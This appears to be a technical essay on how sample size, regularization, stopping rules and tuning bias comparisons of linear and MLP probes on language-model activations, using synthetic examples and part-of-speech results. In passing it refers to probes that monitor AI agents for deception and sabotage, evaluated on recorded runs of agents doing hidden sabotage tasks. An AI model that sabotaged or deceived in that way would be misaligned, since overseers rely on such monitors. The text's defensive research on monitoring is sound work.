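# How training-set size, regularization and tuning distort comparisons of linear and MLP probes

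## What a linear-versus-MLP comparison measures, and what else moves the result

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to detect some property of what the model is processing, such as whether a statement is true, whether the model is lying, or whether a user wants help with an attack. The language model's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to studies from 2015 and 2016 that examined word vectors and translation systems to find out what linguistic information a network's representations contain.

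A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes one weighted sum of the activation and compares it with a threshold. Researchers often train a second probe beside it, a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and compare the scores. They usually take a much higher MLP score to mean that the language model stores the property in a form that no single weighted sum can pick out, and a tie to mean that the property is "linearly represented". *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) calls the difference in scores the linear separability gap and tracks it across a model's layers. The trouble with these readings is that, in Belinkov's account, even a single probe's score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the language model, so the difference between two scores depends on all of these too.

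The comparison matters to people who build detectors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect cyber-attack requests, and report that their findings informed the probes Google DeepMind now runs in its Gemini models. Probes are attractive because they need little extra compute, since the monitored model has already computed the activations. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, train probes to catch deception and sabotage by AI agents, and suspect that the expense of monitoring with a second language model is one reason developers did not watch their agents more closely. If an MLP probe really is better, a linear detector misses cases that a slightly larger one would catch. Those cases stay uncaught if the MLP is trained so badly that it only ties with the linear probe. Builders can also be misled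 into using a bigger probe when the linear one only needed more labels or a better setting.

### The two probes

A language model splits text into tokens and computes a vector of numbers for each token at each layer. This vector, called the activation and written h here, has length d. Hollinsworth and colleagues probe models with d between 2,048 and 8,192. The open-weight models Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-397B both have d = 4,096.

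A linear probe scores an activation as

s(h) = w·h + b

where w is a list of d weights and b is a constant. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit it, passes the score through the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to get a probability, and picks the w and b that make the observed labels most probable. The activations with a score of exactly zero form a flat boundary, a plane in d dimensions.

An MLP probe with one hidden layer scores it as

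s(h) = v·ReLU(Wh + c) + b

Here W has one row for each hidden unit. Each row takes a weighted sum of the activation, c adds a constant to each sum, ReLU replaces negative results with zero, and v combines the outputs. Because different units are zero in different regions of activation space, the decision boundary can bend.

At d = 4,096, the linear probe has 4,096 weights and one constant, or 4,097 parameters. An MLP with 256 hidden units, the width Hollinsworth and colleagues use, has 256 × 4,096 = 1,048,576 weights in W, 256 constants in c, 256 weights in v and the final constant b. The MLP therefore has 1,049,089 parameters, about 256 times as many as the linear probe.

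The raw parameter count overstates the difference between linear and MLP probes in practice. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews error guarantees that depend on limiting the size of a network's weights instead of their number. These guarantees can hold even when the parameters far outnumber the training examples, so a million-parameter probe with small weights may overfit less than its parameter count suggests.

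An MLP probe needs only two hidden units to copy any linear probe exactly, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The best possible MLP probe therefore cannot score below the best possible linear probe.

### Data splits and AUROC

Researchers divide their labelled examples into three parts. They fit the probe's weights on the training set, use the validation set (or development set) to choose between versions of the probe, and report the score on the test set, which should play no part in any earlier choice. The versions differ mostly in their hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as the number of hidden units, the size of each training step, and the model layer from which to take activations.

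The split has to keep related examples together. Kramár and colleagues allow no prompt to appear in more than one part, and Hollinsworth and colleagues keep all rows built from one source prompt on the same side. If near-copies of training examples leak into the test set, a probe can score well by memorizing instead of generalizing, and the probe with more capacity to memorize stands to gain more.

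Most studies in this field score detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC needs no threshold and doesn't shift when one class outnumbers the other, although its random error grows when either class is small. It also doesn't measure how many attacks a probe catches when only one benign request in a hundred may trigger an alarm, which matters for monitoring.

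### Four parts of an observed gap

Learning theorists have long split a classifier's error by cause, originally into error from the limits of the classifier type and error from training on a finite sample. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added a third part for training that stops short of the best fit, and *A Survey on Large-scale Machine Learning* (2020) writes the total as an exact sum of the three. The same decomposition works for probes, with a fourth term for chance variation in the test sample.

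For either probe, consider four scores:

- A is the best score that any probe of that form could reach on the whole population of cases.
- B is the best population score that any settings and any amount of training could extract from the labelled examples in hand.
- C is the population score of the probe the researcher in fact trained and selected.
- D is the score on the test set, the only one of the four that anybody sees.

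A − B is the estimation error, B − C is what imperfect optimization and tuning cost, and D − C is selection and test noise. Subtracting the linear probe's score from the MLP's gives

observed gap = representational gap
  + (estimation error of linear − estimation error of MLP)
  + (optimization and tuning loss of linear − the same loss of MLP)
  + (selection and test noise of MLP − the same noise of linear)

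where the representational gap is the MLP's A minus the linear probe's A. This is an identity and involves no approximation. (Textbook versions usually count every departure from the exact best fit to the training data as optimization error, even a helpful one. Defining B by the best available settings avoids that awkwardness.)

The researcher wants to know the representational gap. This gap cannot be negative, because the MLP can copy the linear probe, so when an MLP scores lower, one of the other terms must be responsible. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of probes that detect hallucination in mixed Hindi and English text, has several such cases. With few examples of the rarer class, its MLPs score well below its linear probes, which the paper suggests is most likely due to overfitting. The paper takes this result as support for preferring linear probes.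 That is reasonable advice for choosing a probe with so little data, but the result is not evidence that truth is stored linearly, since an overfitted MLP would have scored lower whether or not it was.

Estimation error usually hides an MLP advantage. The MLP can fit more of the noise in the sample, so a small training set tends to hurt it more than the linear probe, and this loss shrinks as labels are added. But if the best linear probe has to combine thousands of weak features while a nonlinear boundary can use one strong feature, the linear probe may need more labels than the MLP, in which case a small sample inflates the gap.

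Optimization and tuning can favor either probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues searched for good training settings on Qwen3.5-397B, trying 16 combinations for the linear probe and 32 for the MLP, then repeated the search on Kimi K3. The linear probe's best settings were the same on both models, and it reached a validation AUROC of 0.9230 on Kimi K3. The MLP reached 0.9173 there with its best settings from Qwen and 0.9456 with the best settings found on Kimi K3. Retuning the MLP therefore moved the gap from −0.006 to +0.023 with no change in the activations, the labels or the shape of either probe. If the 5,000 validation rows were independent, the standard error of one such AUROC would be roughly 0.0035, which would make the negative gap hard to distinguish from zero, but not the positive one.

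A finite test set can favour either probe by chance. If the researcher also uses test scores to pick the best version of a probe, the winning score will be too high on average. Suppose that 32 versions of an MLP are equally good and that each test score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 32 scores will on average exceed the true value by about 0.02, which gives the MLP a spurious advantage over a linear probe tried only once. In practice, the versions share a test set, so their errors are correlated, which reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

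Choosing probes on validation data prevents most of this. Kramár and colleagues train every probe from 100 random seeds and keep the one with the lowest validation loss before looking at the test data. Compared with the median seed, this lowers their weighted test error by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003. They also find that the best seed on the test set is often much better than the one their procedure selects, so choosing seeds on test data could make a probe look much better than it is. The spread between seeds is larger for nonlinear probes. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single best solution, which any solver will reach if it runs long enough.

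These definitions also need to specify the population, because the gap can differ between populations. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their final Kimi K3 probes with the borrowed settings, but for up to six passes through the data instead of the one used in the search. On recorded runs of agents carrying out hidden sabotage tasks, averages of these probes over layers scored 0.89 (linear) and 0.94 (MLP). With the same settings, the MLP had matched the linear probe on familiar data, but it led by 0.05 on this unfamiliar data. The longer training may account for some of that difference.

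### Regularization and stopping

Regularization discourages a probe from fitting its training set too closely, most commonly through an L2 penalty. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trains a linear probe by minimizing the average logistic loss plus α‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. The paper correctly tunes α on the development set, since the right value can't be known beforehand.

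Weight decay has a similar effect to an L2 penalty, but it works by multiplying the weights by a number slightly below one after each training step. The two are equivalent under plain gradient descent but, as Hollinsworth and colleagues note, not under the adaptive optimizers that most people use for MLPs. These optimizers rescale each weight's step by the history of its gradients, which changes the effect of a penalty in the loss but not of a separate shrinking step. So a logistic regression with "L2 = 0.01" and an MLP with "weight decay = 0.01" may be regularized very differently.

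Even a true L2 penalty of identical strength affects linear and MLP probes differently. *PathProx* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains the underlying effect in ReLU networks generally. If a hidden unit has incoming weights u and outgoing weight a, doubling u and halving a leaves the unit's output unchanged but changes the sum of squares. Training under the penalty therefore drifts toward the balance that minimizes it, where ‖u‖ = |a| and ½(‖u‖² + a²) equals ‖u‖·|a|. The MLP's penalty thus in effect grows with a product of two sizes, which tends to switch off whole units, while the linear probe's penalty grows with the square of its weights.

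The same value of λ can favor either probe, even when both compute the same linear function. Suppose that function has a weight vector of length r, and the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of squared weights. The linear probe's penalty is then λr²/2. The MLP can compute the function with one hidden unit whose constant term is large enough to keep it active on all the data. If constant terms are not penalized, as is common, the MLP's penalty is λr. At r = 10, the linear probe's penalty is 50λ and the MLP's is 10λ, but at r = 1 they are 0.5λ and λ. Which penalty is larger depends partly on the scale of the activations, because multiplying every activation by ten divides the required r by ten. Hollinsworth and colleagues divide activations by their typical length before passing them to either probe. This fixes the scale but cannot make one value of λ equally strict for both probes, so a fair comparison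 requires tuning λ separately for each.

Early stopping also restrains a probe by keeping its weights small, since they generally start small and grow during training. Training can end when the validation loss stops improving or after a fixed number of steps. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure memorization by giving probes matched tasks with random labels. They use the validation rule by default and test the fixed limit as a separate treatment.

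Early stopping can reduce the number of labels an MLP trains on. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses a 10% validation split to help decide when to stop training its MLPs. If those examples come out of the training set, an MLP with 100 labels trains on 90, which is a real handicap at that size but a trivial one at 100,000.

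A fixed limit creates the opposite risk, that training will end before a probe has learned all it can. In the Qwen3.5-397B search by Hollinsworth and colleagues, each run made one pass through 152,980 examples. The linear probe's validation loss fell with each increase in step size, from 0.620 to 0.499, 0.442 and 0.339, so it was lowest at the largest step size they tried. In 43 of the 48 linear and MLP runs, the best checkpoint was the last. They say a wider search would probably have found lower losses. The AUROCs from that search, 0.925 for the linear probe and 0.956 for the MLP, therefore compare two probes that were both still improving, and we don't know which could have improved more.

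### A linear probe can memorize too

In high dimensions, even a linear probe can memorize its training set, so this risk is not limited to the MLP. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the exact conditions.

The theorem counts labellings. Take p points, label each one positive or negative, and ask how many of the 2^p possible labellings a plane can separate without error. The points must be in general position, which roughly means that no subset of them lines up by coincidence. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives the argument for planes through the origin in N dimensions. Write C(p, N) for the count and add one more point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one labelling of the enlarged set. It extends to two if some separating plane passes through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side.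 Forcing a plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are C(p, N−1) labellings of that sort. Hence

C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1)

and the solution is

C(p, N) = 2 × [sum of the binomial coefficients (p−1 choose i) for i from 0 to N−1].

When p is no larger than N, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^(p−1). The count is then 2^p (*Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, 2026), so a plane can produce every possible labelling.

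A linear probe also has a constant b, so its plane need not pass through the origin. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) explains that this is equivalent to adding one dimension. A probe's plane can therefore split up to d+1 points in general position in d dimensions under any labelling. For example, a straight line can realize all eight labellings of three such points on a sheet of paper. For four points, the formula gives 14 of the 16 labellings.

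At d = 4,096 the guarantee covers 4,097 examples, more than many probing datasets contain. A linear probe should therefore be able to fit 4,000 activations labelled by coin toss without a single training error. It can often fit random labels on larger datasets too. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) puts the limit for random labels at about twice the dimension. This matches the formula, which shows that a plane can separate exactly half of all labellings of 8,194 points.

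Real activations may not be in general position. Prompts written from one template can yield activations that lie in a subspace of far fewer dimensions, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable when general position fails. Slight variation between prompts can restore general position, but a plane that relies on that variation needs very large weights, which an L2 penalty suppresses.

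With fewer examples than dimensions, either probe can easily fit the training labels. If one plane separates the examples, infinitely many do. All of them are perfect on the training data but may perform very differently on new data, and the regularization determines which one the linear probe learns. With balanced classes, a very strong L2 penalty yields a w that points from the average negative activation toward the average positive one. A very weak penalty yields something close to the plane with the widest margin between the classes. With no penalty, the logistic loss has no minimum, so the weights keep growing for as long as training runs and the result depends on the stopping rule. A linear probe trained on 500 labels with its software's default penalty therefore gives only one of many possible solutions. If the MLP it is compared with had its settings tuned, part of any lead the MLP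 shows may come from the tuning.

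## A constructed case in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows the representational gap on real activations, so an observed gap can't be checked against it. With synthetic activations, the researcher chooses how the concept is stored and therefore knows the gap in advance. The two synthetic problems below use d = 4,096, like the Qwen3.5 models above. In the first, a single direction holds the concept, so the representational gap is zero. In the second, the concept is a product of two coordinates, so the best linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5 and the best MLP probe has an AUROC of 1.

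### A concept that lies along one direction

Let each activation be

h = yμ + σz

where the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, μ is a fixed vector, and z is a list of d independent standard normal numbers. The classes form two round clouds centred on μ and −μ. The best possible boundary is the plane midway between them, which classifies a fraction Φ(|μ|/σ) of cases correctly, where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal number falls below t. With |μ| = 2 and σ = 1 that is 0.977, and no MLP can beat it.

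A simple way to estimate the plane from n labelled examples is to subtract the average negative activation from the average positive one and halve the result. For balanced classes this difference-of-means probe has the weights

w = (1/n) Σ yᵢhᵢ = μ + (σ/√n)g

where g is another list of d independent standard normal numbers. A new activation scores w·h = y(w·μ) + σ(w·z). For a given w the second term is normal noise with standard deviation σ|w|, so the probe is right with probability Φ(w·μ / (σ|w|)).

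Sampling noise barely changes the numerator. It equals |μ|² plus a random term of typical size σ|μ|/√n, which at 100 labels is 0.2 against 4. The noise does far more to the length of w, because each of the d coordinates contributes σ²/n to |w|² and these contributions add up to σ²d/n. Hence

accuracy ≈ Φ( |μ|² / (σ√(|μ|² + σ²d/n)) ).

Lelarge and Miolane (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, derive the same formula for |μ| = 1, in the limit where n and d grow in a fixed ratio. The table gives the formula's values for this case. The last column is for a badly regularized linear probe, discussed below.

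| Labels | Difference of means, accuracy | Difference of means, AUROC | Unpenalized least squares, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.977 | 0.89 |
| 4,000 | 0.96 | 0.994 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.996 | 0.93 |
| unlimited | 0.977 | 0.998 | 0.977 |

At 100 labels, a linear probe has an accuracy of 0.72 on a perfectly linear concept, and the missing 0.25 is all estimation error. An MLP can't recover any of this. Lelarge and Miolane show that the difference-of-means rule is optimal among all classifiers, on average over all directions that μ might take. Let S be the sum of the yᵢhᵢ. If μ has a known length, the probability of the training data together with a new activation x labelled v is proportional to exp(μ·(S + vx)/σ²). Averaging this over every direction of μ gives a quantity that grows with the length of S + vx. The better guess is therefore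 v = +1 exactly when S + x is longer than S − x, which happens when S·x is positive, and this is the rule that the difference-of-means probe uses. If an MLP scored 0.80 on this problem with 100 labels, the explanation would be luck or exposure to test data.

This result holds on average over all directions, and a method that favors the right kind of direction can do better. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* shows that noise in the estimated class averages can make almost all linear classifiers perform no better than chance, even when the classes are perfectly separable. It recommends selecting a subset of important features first. If μ involves only 20 of the 4,096 coordinates, a method that does this will beat the difference of means, and so might an MLP whose training happens to favor a few coordinates. The MLP would do better because it needed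 fewer labels to find the same plane.

### What the penalty does to the linear probe

As mentioned earlier, a very strong L2 penalty turns logistic regression into the difference-of-means probe. To see why, suppose we minimize the average logistic loss plus (λ/2)|w|². Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

λw = (1/n) Σ yᵢpᵢhᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe assigns to the wrong label for example i. As λ grows, w shrinks toward zero and the scores shrink with it. For balanced classes every pᵢ then approaches ½, which leaves w ≈ (1/2λ) × (1/n) Σ yᵢhᵢ. This points in the same direction as the difference of means, and its length affects neither the ranking of cases nor the side of the boundary on which they fall. The constant b settles so that the boundary runs midway between the two class averages. "Strong" here means strong enough to keep the training scores well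 below 1. With 1,000 labels those scores are about 4/λ, so λ has to be well above 4.

Early stopping can produce the same probe. If training starts from zero weights, every pᵢ is initially ½, and a single gradient step on the full training set moves w along the difference of means. Further steps move w away from that direction.

Several papers confirm that heavy regularization is right for this kind of data. *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) proves that averaging each class is optimal for round Gaussian clouds of equal size, and notes that this gives the same classifications as least squares with an infinite L2 penalty. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) repeats an earlier finding that, under both the hinge loss and the squared loss, an infinite penalty is best for two balanced Gaussian clouds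 and a finite penalty is best for unbalanced ones. One possible reason for the difference follows from the equation above. When the classes are unequal, w still shrinks along the difference of means as the penalty grows, but b approaches the log of the class ratio. Eventually b outweighs w·h, and the probe puts every case in the larger class. AUROC would not show this failure because it does not depend on the threshold.

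The last column of the table is for a linear probe trained without a penalty. It fits the labels by least squares, choosing the smallest weights if several solutions fit equally well. By standard random-matrix estimates, the number inside Φ is the value for the difference of means multiplied by √(1 − n/d) when n is below d and by √(1 − d/n) when n is above it. At 100 labels this factor is 0.99, so leaving out the penalty makes almost no difference. At 4,000 labels it is 0.15, and accuracy is 0.61, down from 0.89 with a quarter as many labels. Accuracy drops because the probe has barely enough weights to fit every label exactly, and it does so by putting very large weights on directions in which the training activations vary little.

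An MLP trained on the same 4,000 labels with sensible weight decay could score well below its ceiling of 0.96 and still easily beat this linear probe. If it scored 0.85, the observed gap would be +0.24, even though the concept has no nonlinear part. In the earlier decomposition, the whole gap would come from the linear probe's tuning loss, since a better penalty would have raised the linear probe to 0.96 on the same labels.

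These figures are for least squares. With logistic regression, the error will peak at different sample sizes and by a different amount. *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture* (2020), which analyzes ridge, hinge and logistic classifiers, describes a similar peak at weak regularization and finds that the right penalty sometimes brings the error down to the theoretical minimum.

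Real activations also differ from round clouds. If the noise is larger in some directions than in others, the best plane tilts away from the difference of means, and an extreme penalty prevents the probe from learning the tilt. So an infinite penalty isn't a safe default, and the researcher has to tune λ, which also takes labels. Lelarge and Miolane remark that with very few labels the validation set becomes too small to tune anything.

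### A concept stored as a product

In the second problem, each coordinate of the activation is +1 or −1 by an independent fair coin toss, and the label is y = x₁x₂. For example, x₁ could indicate whether a statement is true and x₂ whether the language model affirms it, so that y is +1 for honest answers and −1 for dishonest ones. This is the XOR problem, named after the logical operation "one or the other but not both".

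No linear probe can rank these cases better than chance. Reversing the sign of every coordinate turns w·x into −w·x but leaves x₁x₂ unchanged, so the scores within each class are distributed symmetrically around zero. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is therefore also symmetric around zero, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any w. With unlimited data, logistic regression would return w = 0.

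Accuracy, however, depends on where the linear boundary lies. A boundary through the origin classifies exactly half the cases correctly, but a shifted one can cut off a single corner of the square formed by x₁ and x₂ and classify three of the four corners correctly. A linear probe can therefore reach 75% accuracy even though its AUROC is 0.5. It cannot classify all four corners correctly, because by Cover's formula only 14 of the 16 labellings of four points are linearly separable, and this labelling and its reverse are the other two.

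An MLP solves the problem with four hidden units. Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), four ReLU units can compute

|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| = 2x₁x₂.

If the coordinates agree, the left side is 2 − 0, and if they differ it is 0 − 2. (Two units are enough if the probe also uses its output constant, because |x₁ + x₂| − 1 equals x₁x₂.)

A linear probe can also solve the problem if the researcher feeds it products of coordinates instead of the coordinates themselves. In 4,096 dimensions there are 4,096 squares and 8,386,560 products of two different coordinates. The probe therefore needs 8,390,656 weights, eight times as many as the 256-unit MLP, though only one of the features is useful. Suppose we fit the difference of means to these features. On ±1 coordinates the squares are constant and drop out, leaving P = 8,386,560 products. The useful product contributes exactly y to the score, while sampling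 noise in the other weights adds a term with variance close to P/n, where n is the number of labels. The accuracy is then about Φ(√(n/P)), which is 0.51 with 10,000 labels and 0.63 with a million. Reaching 0.92 takes d², or 16.8 million, labels.

Reducing the dimension first could help because it leaves fewer quadratic features. In 50 dimensions there are only 1,275, of which 1,225 are products of different coordinates. If the reduction leaves x₁ and x₂ intact, the same formula gives 0.82 with 1,000 labels and 0.998 with 10,000.

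Principal component analysis (PCA), the usual way to reduce the number of dimensions, keeps the directions along which the activations vary most, without using the labels. It works well if x₁ and x₂ are among the most prominent features of the activation. In this problem, however, the activations vary equally in every direction, so the 50 directions PCA keeps depend on chance variation in the sample, and they retain on average 50/4,096, or 1.2%, of each coordinate's variance. If PCA removes either x₁ or x₂ entirely, what remains is statistically independent of the label, and no probe can do better than guessing. Picking the coordinates that correlate best with the label doesn't help either, because x₁ and x₂ each have zero correlation with their product.

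### How many labels the MLP needs

An MLP can solve the product problem with very few hidden units, but it still has to find the right weights. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, study how many examples this takes, and their answer depends on whether the network has an L2 penalty. Their data are the four corners above, rotated by 45 degrees and shrunk. Positive examples have (+1, 0) or (−1, 0) in the first two coordinates, negative ones have (0, +1) or (0, −1), and the other d − 2 coordinates are coin tosses. (The two informative coordinates have a variance of ½ and the noise coordinates a variance of 1, so with enough data PCA would discard the informative ones first.)

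They compare two ways of learning from these data with a ReLU network that has one hidden layer. One is the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that describes very wide networks whose weights start out large and have no penalty. Such a network can fit its training data while its hidden units hardly move, so it behaves like a linear classifier on a huge fixed set of random features. The other is the network at the global minimum of the logistic loss plus an L2 penalty. Their theorem has two parts:

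- With n ≤ d² examples, every classifier that the kernel can produce has an error rate above some fixed constant. This holds with probability at least 1 − d⁻⁵ over the draw of the examples.
- With at least four hidden units and a sufficiently weak penalty (λ at most one over a polynomial in n), the regularized network's error rate is at most a constant times √(d/n).

The number of examples the regularized network needs grows in proportion to d, while the kernel needs at least on the order of d². If the unspecified constant in the second part were 1, the network would need about 410,000 labels to reach a 10% error rate at d = 4,096. The kernel needs more examples because it has to spread its weight over all its random features, whereas the network can turn its hidden units toward the two directions that matter.

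Wei and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which a ten-unit network labeled 20-dimensional inputs. They trained two copies of a network on 200 examples from the same large initial weights, one with an L2 coefficient of 0.0005 and one with no penalty. Without the penalty, few hidden units changed which examples they responded to. The penalized copy moved further from its starting point and did better on test data. Two MLP probes of the same shape may therefore differ in whether they learn new features at all, and a single hyperparameter can cause the difference.

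The theorem's weakness is that it applies only at the global minimum. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches it in a polynomial number of steps, but only for infinitely wide networks and under a smoothness condition that ReLU doesn't meet. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, points out that neither finding the global minimum nor training an infinitely wide network is computationally feasible, and proves a result for ordinary training. Her network has ReLU units, and she trains both layers together by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on the logistic loss, which is how most people train MLP probes apart from the choice of optimizer. When the label is the product of two coordinates, the network's loss goes to zero as d grows, with d times a power of log d training examples.

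A set of d examples can be enough to find one product among d²/2 if we look for directions before looking for products. The directions can be found from the d × d matrix (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, which with unlimited data has only two nonzero eigenvalues, +1 along the direction x₁ + x₂ and −1 along x₁ − x₂. Sampling adds noise whose eigenvalues are of order √(d/n), or about 0.2 at 100,000 labels, so the two true eigenvalues are much larger in magnitude than the noise. The quadratic probe sums the noise from all 8.4 million products and would have an accuracy of only 0.54 with the same labels.

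Gradient descent searches in a similar way. In Glasgow's analysis, all the weights start small, and while they remain small, each hidden unit evolves almost independently of the others. The part of its weights that lies along a useful direction grows exponentially from a tiny random value. This first phase takes a number of steps proportional to log d divided by the step size, and the network's output stays near zero throughout, so its loss hardly improves. A rule that stops training when the validation loss levels off could easily end the run during this phase. The researcher would then record chance accuracy for the MLP and conclude that the activations do not contain the concept.

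Her theorem does not closely match how probes are trained in practice. It assumes fresh examples at every step, while probes usually see the same labels many times. Each batch must contain at least d times a power of log d examples, so at d = 4,096 one step uses more labels than many probing datasets have. The result also holds only for "large enough" d, with constants she does not specify. The required width seems to be less of an obstacle. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) proves that 20 hidden units are enough in any dimension, for a simplified network that squares its inputs, keeps its output weights fixed and trains on a linear loss.

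Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, extend the d-example result to a broad class of polynomials in a few hidden directions, and here the stopping time enters the mathematics directly. They train the first layer for T steps, then fit the second layer on new data. Each step multiplies a unit's weights by a matrix like the one above. Too few steps leave sampling noise in the weights. With too many steps every unit turns toward the strongest hidden direction and loses the weaker ones. If κ is the ratio between the strongest and the weakest signal, their guarantee requires n to be at least of order

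d·log d·T²·κ^(2T) + d^(1+1/T)·κ².

With κ = 2, d = 4,096 and the unknown constant set to 1, this comes to 67 million labels for one step, 3.2 million for two and 20 million for three. These are numbers of labels that would be enough, not the fewest needed, and the constant is invented, so they are a poor guide to what a real probe would need. They do show that the stopping time can strongly affect the number of labels, and that a rate "proportional to d" doesn't guarantee that a small number will be enough at a realistic d. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues trained four-unit networks on n = d^α examples and found that the smallest successful α fell toward 1 as d increased. At d = 4,096, an exponent of 1.1 means 9,400 labels and 1.5 means 262,000.

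### Representable but out of reach

The difference between what an MLP can compute and what it can learn grows quickly as the label becomes a product of more coordinates. An MLP with k + 1 hidden units can compute the product of any k coordinates. The product depends only on their sum, which takes k + 1 values, and a piecewise linear function with k + 1 ReLU units can match the product at each value. A product of four coordinates therefore needs at most five hidden units, and the representational gap is again 0.5 in AUROC.

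However, the known sample requirements grow as a power of d that rises with k. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) reviews earlier guarantees for SGD, including one of order d^(k+1) for a network of constant width and a later one of order d^(k−1). Glasgow reports a conjecture that SGD on standard networks cannot do substantially better than the second rate. Ignoring constants, that rate requires 16.8 million labels for a product of three coordinates at d = 4,096, and 69 billion for a product of four. No probing study has 69 billion labels, so if the conjecture is right, both probes would score at chance on a concept that a five-unit MLP could classify perfectly, and the observed gap between them would be zero.

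This argument is about gradient descent, not the information in the labels. Someone who knew that the label was an exact product of two of the 4,096 coordinates could find the pair from 40 labels, since a wrong pair fits 40 labels by luck with probability 2⁻⁴⁰ and there are only 8.4 million pairs to try. For products of four coordinates, 60 labels would be enough, but the search would cover about 12 trillion combinations. This kind of search doesn't work when the relevant directions don't line up with the coordinate axes, and there is no general reason for them to line up in a language model. Glasgow notes that methods that treat all directions alike need on the order of d examples even for a product of two.

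The argument also assumes that no single feature predicts the label, which is true when the features are fair, independent coin tosses. Real features are seldom balanced and independent. Suppose that x₁ is +1 in 60% of cases instead of 50%, for example because most statements in the dataset are true. Then x₂ alone agrees with the product x₁x₂ 60% of the time. A linear probe now scores above chance, so the concept looks partly linear although its definition hasn't changed. An MLP also has a direction it can learn first.

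The form of the labels also matters. The polynomials that Zhang and colleagues study include products of many coordinates, yet the number of training examples their guarantee requires grows only about as fast as d, because the inputs are Gaussian and the network is trained on the polynomial's numerical value. A probe is usually trained on yes-or-no labels. For a product of Gaussian coordinates, such labels keep the sign and discard the size, while a product of ±1 coordinates has only a sign to begin with. A researcher with real activations doesn't know which of these situations applies, so an MLP probe at chance after 10,000 labels is compatible both with a product of three features and with no trace of the concept.

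## Part-of-speech tagging: which regularizers restrain an MLP probe

With real activations, a researcher can change one training choice at a time and measure how each probe's score changes. Hewitt and Liang did this in 2019, in what seems to have been the first systematic study of how to restrain a probe. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, so their numbers are not a guide to modern models. But researchers still use their method, and some of the regularizers they found ineffective remain popular.

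Their main task is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The labels come from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English text, and the training set has 39,832 sentences. The probe's only input is the word's activation in ELMo's first layer. A linear probe computes one weighted sum per tag and picks the tag with the largest sum. The default MLP probe has one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units.

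### Random labels for whole words

A probe may tag accurately because the activations represent parts of speech, or because it recognizes each word from its activation and has memorized the word's usual tag. Hewitt and Liang built a control task to find out how much a probe can memorize. They draw a random tag for each distinct word (or "word type"), in proportion to how common the tags are, and give it to every occurrence of the word, so "dog" might always be an adverb. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them in new sentences only by identifying the word and recalling its tag. It can only guess on words that never occurred in training.

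Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus the same kind of probe's accuracy on the control task. The table gives both in percent, for the development set.

| Probe | Tagging accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, 0.4 dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 units (default) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
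| MLP, 1,000 units, 0.4 dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The default MLP scores 0.1 points higher than the default linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points higher on random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's greater capacity may explain its small gain in accuracy. The table doesn't include the variation between random seeds, so the 0.1-point gain could also be due to chance.

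The two smallest probes make a cleaner comparison. A rank-10 linear probe and an MLP with ten hidden units both reduce the activation to ten weighted sums before scoring the tags, and the MLP differs only in passing those sums through ReLU. That nonlinearity adds 0.2 points of tagging accuracy and almost 17 points of memorization. (The paper's table and introduction give this MLP ten units, but one sentence gives it 45, in which case the match is less exact.)

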